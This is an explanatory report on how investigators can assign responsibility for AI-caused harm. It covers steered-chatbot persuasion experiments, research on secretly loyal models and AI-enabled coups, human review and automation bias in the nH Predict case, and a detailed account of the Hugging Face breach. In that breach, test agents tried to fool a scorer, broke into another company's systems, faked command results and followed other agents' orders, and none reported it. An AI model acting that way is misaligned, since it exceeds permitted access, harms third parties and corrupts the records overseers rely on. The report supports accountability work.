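Proof that someone steered the output doesn't establish how much harm the steering did. Several experiments have tested whether a slanted chatbot changes its users' opinions, and in most of them it did.

Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, and had each of them talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning the slant. In one of two tasks, participants discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version reduced support among participants from both parties. The odds of a larger move in the conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral version.

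In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised veterans' share by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). After talking to the liberal version, Republicans cut public safety's share by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3) and raised education's by 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4).

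The slant did not work in every case. The liberal version won no more support for liberal topics than the neutral version did, apparently because the neutral version had already moved people in that direction. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a model without special instructions has no influence.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared steered and unsteered conversations more directly, in a randomised experiment with American voters. Explicitly prompting a model to argue one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with unsteered conversations. They detected no persuasive effect when the same models talked without such a prompt. This is evidence for the control claim, because a person's instruction made the difference.

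Results from ordinary models support the same conclusion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations about policy questions between people and six models, and found no significant overall difference between the models in their effect on beliefs. People's views did not seem to shift much further, or in a different direction, depending on which company's model they used.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that prompting and further training affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did. Some effects lasted for weeks. The more persuasive models were sometimes less accurate, so an operator who wants to persuade people may also misinform them.

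Users seem to have some protection if they know about the slant in advance. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to a version of ChatGPT that argued against their misconceptions about economics. The chatbot was less persuasive when researchers had first told people it was politically biased. Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed the slant for themselves changed their views just as much as those who didn't, but they did not assign people at random to notice it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment with randomised warnings is better evidence, and it suggests that disclosure helps.

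Knowing where a model comes from may matter less. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 participants moved towards the position a chatbot argued for, whichever country they believed it came from. They moved more slowly on political topics than on others.

The experiments show that steering can work, but we can't use them to determine how many people Grok persuaded in May 2025. They measured opinions stated soon after a conversation, not votes, and people in a study may pay more attention than ordinary users.

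### Hidden loyalties

Every method described so far leaves some trace in the answers ordinary users receive. A more worrying possibility is a model that behaves normally for almost everyone but serves one person or government when it matters. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a model's deliberately instilled and undisclosed orientation towards advancing a particular actor's interests. If xAI's explanation is true, Grok 4's use of Musk's views was not a secret loyalty under this definition.

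*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) explains why this could be dangerous. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal to one leader without anyone else knowing. The report concerns future systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber attack. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would then build it into the one after. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, mention a 10 per cent likelihood over 30 years. That figure is a judgement and isn't based on a record of past cases.

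Laboratory work suggests that a limited form of hidden steering is already possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to a politician in small models. They largely failed to detect it by questioning the models from the outside, but inspecting the training data revealed planted examples. Data inspection may not always work, since models have picked up traits from data that looked harmless, according to research cited in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

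A reader responding to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* objected that "loyalty" is the wrong word for software that lacks a person's continuity from one conversation to the next. The definition can still hold, since it depends on what someone trained the model to do and whether they hid it, not on any feeling of allegiance.

The post raises two practical problems for attackers. Training might produce a broader loyalty than the attacker wanted. A model meant to favour North Korea on a few subjects might start supporting authoritarian governments in general, which would give it away. The writer doubts this will stop attackers for long, since experiments have already produced loyalties that stayed narrow. Hiding the loyalty may be harder, because developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and its messages to other systems, while an employer can't monitor a human spy's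 thoughts.

A hidden loyalty also has a beneficiary, so investigators can start with the people who might gain from one. The post estimates that about 25people's interests are worth testing for first, plus up to roughly 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with the necessary access. A tester can give the model the same realistic scenario several times, changing only the name of the person who stands to gain. If the model helps one executive but refuses comparable people, that is evidence of favouritism. The tester would still need training records to show that someone trained the model to behave this way on purpose.

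Two other defences rely on the attacker's limits. One person is unlikely to compromise every AI company, so a government can have rival companies' models check each other's work. An attacker who uses AI systems for the technical work must also instruct them at some point, probably in plain language that a log would record. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that a specific beneficiary makes the problem easier to address.

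These defences are weakest against the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. Senior executives may be able to bypass monitoring, and an attacker with access to the training process could also tamper with the monitoring system. Checking rival models against each other helps less if one company gets far ahead, which is more likely than not, according to the post.

Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* objected that a leader who feared a rival's coup might install allies to supervise the AI companies, and so gain the control that the supervision was meant to prevent. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that no one person can remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight, and that leaders may never try if they see no clear opportunity.

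## Testing whether the human reviewer could really decide

Organisations often answer a complaint about an automated decision by saying that a person approved it. Suppose the benefits agency tells the tenant that a review officer signed her refusal. The officer shares responsibility for the result if he could have declined to sign, but otherwise his signature is very little evidence of who decided.

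With a human in the loop, a person must approve, or can change, an automated output before it takes effect. Some organisations instead have someone supervise the whole system and step in when the overall figures look wrong. This approach can handle far more cases, but the supervisor notices harm to individuals late, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### What a reviewer needs

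A reviewer has real control only if five conditions are all met. The officer needs the relevant information, which means the tenant's payslips and the reasons for the output, not just the word "ineligible", and he needs enough time to read it. He needs the competence to recognise a mistake, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases that the system is known to have got wrong. He needs the authority to reject the output, and has to know that he has it. Finally, disagreeing must not damage his career. Even a daily target for closed cases can penalise disagreement, because overriding a refusal usually takes longer than signing it.

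| Condition | Records to request | Signs that the condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Screenshots of the reviewer's screen, logs of which documents he opened | The screen showed only a recommendation, or he signed without opening the file |
| Time | Time between opening and signing each case, daily caseloads | Most cases took less time than reading the file would |
| Competence | Qualifications, training material, results on known errors | Nobody taught him how the system fails |
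| Authority | Written powers, past overrides and what happened to them | A manager or the software reversed his changes |
| No penalty | Staff targets, performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records, emails about overrides | Managers questioned or marked down people who disagreed |

Time is often the easiest condition to check. An officer who signs 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of 90 seconds for each. Individual cases can differ widely from that average, so an investigator should ask for the time spent on every case.

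Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months in a process that used AI, according to a ProPublica review cited in CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. A lawsuit alleges that Cigna's system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Nobody can read a medical file in a second, but signing a batch might still be defensible if every claim in it had the same clerical error, so it also matters what the claims had in common.

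### Why a low override rate proves little

Journalists often ask for the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A very low rate can mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that they are carefully checking a very accurate system. If the officer reviews 1,000 refusals and changes 20 of them, all correctly, the override rate is 2%, but that doesn't show whether any of the other 980 should also have been changed.

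| | Accurate system | Inaccurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Refusals the officer changes | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of wrong refusals he catches | 100% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals that tenants receive | 0 | 180 |

The override rate depends on three quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that he changes by mistake, then:

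override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Most agencies know only the override rate. A high rate is no easier to interpret than a low one, because the officer may be overturning correct refusals. To find *c*, which measures whether the review works, somebody has to establish which outputs were wrong. Independent staff can decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the system's answer, or managers can plant test cases with known errors.

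A change in the override rate can be more informative than the rate alone. Suppose officers overrode 8 per cent of the software's refusals before managers introduced a daily target and 2 per cent afterwards. If the software was the same and the applicants were similar, the target probably explains the drop.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Reviewers who could disagree with a system may still not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An agency creates the same obstacle if it lets the officer agree with one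 click but requires him to write a paragraph to disagree.

The size of the effect varies with who is reviewing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent and the cadets at 3.9 per cent, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Cadets differ from the public in age, selection and much else, so we cannot credit their training with the whole difference. The experiment also measured only one kind of failure, and its figures don't include problems that reviewers miss because the system never flagged them.

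Much of the older evidence may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on realistic versions of their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks.

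But expertise doesn't remove the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. A benefits officer with a target of 300 cases a day may also be more like the hurried online workers than like a specialist in a study.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a capable system erodes the skills that oversight requires. An officer who has decided claims himself for ten years can recognise an odd refusal. After several years of approving the system's outputs, he may have lost that skill, and his replacement may never have had it. The officer is then least prepared for the rare, unfamiliar cases where the agency most needs him.

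The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance and addressing the mental shortcuts behind automation bias might reduce the bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* says that organisations can measure the quality of oversight from reviewers' behaviour. An agency that claims to have dealt with automation bias should therefore be able to produce its own measurements.

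### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022), he argues that people generally can't do what oversight policies ask of them. The policies therefore offer false reassurance, and an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend. When the algorithm does harm, the agency's leaders and its supplier can blame the reviewer, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

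Green also argues that reviewing individual cases cannot fix an unfair or inaccurate algorithm. In Robodebt, for example, a reviewer who checked that the software had averaged a person's income correctly would have approved an unlawful debt. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification to public review before adopting the algorithm.

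One reply is that the first step is too general. If experts on familiar tasks show little or no automation bias, then some reviewers can do what the policies ask. Poor oversight may also result from badly designed jobs, which employers can change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked but critical part of oversight. Having no reviewer at all may also be worse, since no official would then hear the tenant's case.

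These replies show that good review is possible, but not that a particular agency provides it. An agency that bought software to save staff time has a reason not to give its reviewers more time. Green's position is therefore persuasive as a rule about the burden of proof. An agency that relies on its reviewers should have to show that they catch errors, and if it has never measured this, having reviewers is not a defence. His argument is much weaker against an agency that has tested its reviewers and published the results.

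### nH Predict: who ended the payments?

An ongoing American lawsuit depends on what human reviewers did. Medicare is public health insurance for older Americans, and Medicare Advantage lets private insurers provide it. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought a company called naviHealth in 2020 to manage patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home.

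The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces three 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet. They obtained internal documents about how managers used these estimates. In 2022, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, which the company narrowed to less than 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay for 101 days at most. If one of them needed five extra days, the other nine had to leave a combined four days early.

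The company may have tightened the rule less than the change from 3 to 1 per cent suggests. The 2022 document did not mention short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. The 2023 target counted them, and they would offset longer stays.

UnitedHealth replies that physicians decide. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve care but not deny it. Possible denials go to a medical director, a licensed physician who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict". The company has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

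Even if this is true, the software could still have had a large influence. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, although they make the final choice of date. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician. Extending the stay helps the patient, but a target based on length of stay discourages coordinators from doing so. An investigator who examined only the physicians' signatures would miss this.

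The evidence on the five conditions is mixed. Competence is the hardest to dispute, because the medical directors are physicians and receive eight to twelve weeks of training. They also had the authority to approve more care.

It is less clear whether they used the relevant information. Ross and Herman report that in 2021 staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for longer stays. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of such complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old woman no longer qualified for care. She had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, but the case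 shows that a physician's reasoning could include the estimate.

One case manager, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. This is evidence about coordinators' time, not physicians'. The ratio of coordinators to medical directors wouldn't show how much time physicians had either, because we would still need to know how many cases the coordinators referred.

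Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. Her account is consistent with a penalty for disagreement, but the late filing makes it hard to tell whether disagreement contributed to her firing. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked at the reasons when an employee missed it.

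UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) takes a broader position, denying the whole paragraph about the target and discipline. That paragraph also alleged that the company intended to limit its employees' discretion, so we cannot tell from the denial whether UnitedHealth disputes that the target existed.

Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the software was useful and that the problem was how managers applied it. If they are right, the case supports the control claim, because people turned an estimate into a deadline. UnitedHealth's defenders can fairly add that nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients more time than necessary, and that many patients prefer to recover at home.

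The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence, including evidence that bears on staff incentives. A summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, lists training material, performance reviews, pay data and analyses of nH Predict. The company must also identify the coordinators and medical directors who took part in denying care to 300 patients. Some records go back to January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth's plans began using the software, so that the plaintiffs can compare staff incentives before and after.

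The judge cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and management methods along with its software, so comparing the rates before and after can't separate their effects.

Nobody has yet proved the central allegation. The case was still at the evidence stage in September 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not certified the case as a class action.

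### The alleged 90 per cent error rate

The 90 per cent error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges "upon information and belief" that over 90 per cent of denials are reversed, either in internal appeals or before federal administrative judges. This is a reversal rate among the patients who appealed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to relate to market-wide data.

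Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 1 per cent of them, and the appeal bodies overturn 90 per cent of those. That establishes 900 errors. The appeal bodies uphold the other 100 appealed denials, and nobody has checked the remaining 99,000. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.9 per cent, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.9 per cent, if they were all wrong.

The appeal rate is also uncertain. The complaint puts it at roughly 0.2 per cent, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that about 12 per cent of denied requests for advance approval are appealed, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeed.

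| Per 100,000 denials | 0.2% appeal, 90% succeed | 1% appeal, 90% succeed | 12% appeal, 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 180 | 900 | 9,600 |
| Denials nobody checked | 99,800 | 99,000 | 88,000 |
| Possible error rate | 0.18% to 99.98% | 0.9% to 99.9% | 9.6% to 97.6% |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal even with strong cases. An appeal can also succeed because the patient supplied new documents or because the insurer did not contest it. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth often chose not to contest appeals.

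A denial can also be wrong when the prediction behind it is right. The software might correctly estimate that similar patients stay 17 days on average, and a manager might then wrongly treat day 17 as a limit for someone sicker than average. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that about 95 per cent of appealed denials of nursing-home stays ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth handled. That small gap gives little reason to think nH Predict made denials less accurate than other insurers' methods did.

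These reversal rates are still serious evidence about the human review, because it is hard to see why later reviewers would so often disagree with physicians who had examined each patient carefully. The best way to learn about patients who did not appeal is to have independent clinicians reassess a random sample of their denials without seeing the software's estimate. If the clinicians found 120 errors in a sample of 400, they would estimate an error rate of 30 per cent among all unappealed denials, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

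### Legal tests of human involvement

In the American case, the court let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In Europe, the test comes from legislation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorised by a law that includes safeguards. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves every decision. European data protection authorities state in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement.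 The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Similar reasoning could apply to the software supplier in the benefit case if the agency's officers nearly always followed its score, even though the supplier never refused anyone. A low override rate would be relevant evidence, because the test depends on how heavily people relied on the score, not on whether the score was right.

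Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, Article 14 is useful as a checklist, but a benefits agency that falls short of it has not broken the Act.

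The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old rule did, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

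None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum override rate, so a British tenant who claimed that the officer's involvement was not meaningful would have to rely on the details of the officer's work. If the officer signed 300 refusals a day, saw only the word "ineligible" and had never successfully reversed a refusal, the agency would find it hard to argue that he had decided anything.

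## Judging a claim that an AI agent acted on its own

The review officer in the benefit case had a finished output to accept or reject. With an AI agent, there may be no such output to review before harm occurs, because the agent pursues a goal through a series of actions with tools, such as running code or opening websites, with little human intervention. When one of those actions does harm, the company behind the agent may say that nobody told the agent to take it. The company may be right, which makes this the hardest test of the control claim.

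Suppose the benefits agency asks an agent to confirm a tenant's earnings from the documents she uploaded. The agent finds her email password in one of them, logs in to her account and reads her messages to her employer. An investigator should ask four separate questions:

1. Did anyone instruct the agent to do this?
2. Did anyone forbid it?
3. Could the people in charge have foreseen it?
4. Could someone have stopped it?

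The claim that "nobody told it to" is only about whether anyone instructed the agent to log in. The agency's instructions may have mentioned only the uploaded documents, or even ruled out everything else. But if the supplier had warned in the spring that the agent sometimes used passwords it came across, managers could have foreseen the login. If the agency had a live log of the agent's actions, someone could have stopped it.

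Prompts and access permissions show what people told the agent to do and not to do. Earlier tests and alerts show what they could have foreseen, and staff rotas and shutdown procedures show who could have intervened.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is by OpenAI, and the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the work and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did.

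OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden code. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness per task. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible by the permitted method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

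OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its commercial products, because they would have hidden how capable the models were. The test also ran without the system prompts that tell commercial versions to stay within bounds, and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI also did not run the monitors it used in many training runs to check agents' written reasoning. The need to measure capability explains the missing filters but not the missing monitors, since an alert to staff would not by itself have changed an agent's score.

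Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, using an internal server as an improvised message board. Roughly 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, obtained credentials and downloaded private data.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas OpenAI put more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Many agents already had the hidden code, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject it because they had not used the permitted method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

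About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model with its hacking filters off. OpenAI can therefore attribute most, but not all, of the breach to an experimental prototype.

### Did anyone instruct or forbid the attack?

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators found that a person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the victim's view was similar. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

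The attack also went beyond what OpenAI had allowed. Under the instructions, agents would fail if they used any method except the specified weakness, and the isolation also indicated that other companies' systems were off limits. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

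The transcripts and instructions described in August contradict two other accounts. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. The economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that the models had broken no explicit rule.

They also bear on a claim by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator. On 25 September he said he would resist describing agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he also said companies had sometimes described systems as acting beyond human control, but reviews of audit trails then showed that the systems were carrying out instructions.

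Ferguson named no incident, so he may have had others in mind. His statement is wrong about the Hugging Face incident unless "instructions" means only the general goal. OpenAI told the agents to pass the test, and they were still trying to pass it when they broke into another company, but OpenAI had not told them to break in.

Two findings give his view some support. One is that many agents were following orders, though the orders came from other agents. A few agents acted as coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool and believes the habit spread to improvised channels.

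OpenAI also discovered later that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour during training. For example, it asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI's choices therefore helped to produce the behaviour, although nobody at the company seems to have chosen it. This fits Hilbert's comparison of a developer to someone who loads a die without choosing the roll.

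Anyone who cites an audit trail should check that it is accurate. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained command results that agents had faked. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Its statement and the findings of Wijk and colleagues may refer to different logs, so an investigator should find out which logs each covers before relying on either.

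There was also far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors. Their main findings also rest on quotations they checked by hand, messages they traced to individual agents, and interviews with OpenAI's researchers.

### What staff had already seen

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to argue that the breach followed a series of missed warnings. The table lists the main warnings and the alert that finally led OpenAI to act.

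| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Took no action to shut the runs down, according to Nguyen and colleagues |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
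| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | Took the server offline, removed credentials and blocked the known route, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach | Began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

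By 5 July OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents in this test would again try to get past its controls, but less reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face. Agents in training had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, but this could have warned OpenAI only if someone there knew about it before July.

A list of warnings can make an outcome look more obvious than it was. Nguyen and colleagues' list does this in its entry for 27 June, which includes the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. Those figures describe a second message board, which agents set up on 8 July after OpenAI's repairs had wiped the first. The second board didn't exist when the June responders were working, so an investigator would need their notes to know how serious the situation looked to them.

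OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a quicker response. It also says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may excuse those leaders in part, but it doesn't excuse the company, because one team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had identified it in June. An investigator should find out why neither group's knowledge reached the people who restarted the tests. Nguyen and colleagues mention that OpenAI has since fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. The investigator should ask all three what they reported, to whom and when.

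### Who could have stopped it?

People at OpenAI had at least two clear chances to prevent the breach. They could have stopped the test on 27 June, or kept it switched off after 5 July until they understood what the agents had been doing.

Once the tests resumed, better monitoring might have been enough. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in late August for checking agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By then it had spent weeks studying the incident, so the version available in July might have done worse. An agent had written that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued on PBS that OpenAI should have had a system looking for statements like that.

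OpenAI also reran the test with the software and system prompt from its commercial products, and the model's tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the company's choice of settings mattered, although OpenAI ran the experiment itself and calls related results preliminary.

A hundredfold reduction may still be too small at this scale. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack an outside system, ten still would after the reduction. In July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others to use.

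The July repairs also show the risk of relying on patches. Staff blocked the route that agents had used, but within about a day of the restart the agents found another, through a flaw nobody had known about. Fixing each fault as it appeared would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI needed to stop the test or watch the agents closely.

OpenAI could always shut the agents down by switching off the machines they ran on because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, the agents had not copied themselves to other computers. But the shutdown was slow; OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

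### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines described the agents as having "gone rogue". Nguyen and colleagues object that the phrase hides decisions by management. They see a model's outputs as simply the result of human processes and decisions, and warn that an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour could end up making the company's case for it. They would treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar argument on a programme featured by the AI Now Institute. She calls talk of autonomy "a convenient framing" that excuses OpenAI while making its products look extremely powerful. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues along the same lines and also objects to words such as "escape" and "hallucinate".

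Others think this plays down what the agents did. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts the word "rogue" because the agents acted without any human's knowledge or approval. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, whose writer spent four years working on safety at OpenAI, argues that AI is no longer "simply a tool of its wielder". It also criticises OpenAI for mishandling three separate alarms, so seeing AI as more than a tool is compatible with faulting the company.

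Part of the dispute is about what "rogue" means. These agents were rogue if the word means doing something no human approved, but not if it means that humans can't shut them down. If it means having a will of their own, no one can tell from the reports whether they were rogue, and an investigator doesn't need to decide. "Acted outside its instructions" is a better phrase for a formal finding, because someone can check it against the instructions.

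The more important disagreement is whether ordinary good practice would prevent the next incident. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. They are largely right about this breach, given the unused monitors and the decision to restart, but the agents' conduct should worry a careful operator. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, although many had written that it was out of scope, and only a few refused. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. Good practice therefore can't rely on agents to restrain or report one another.

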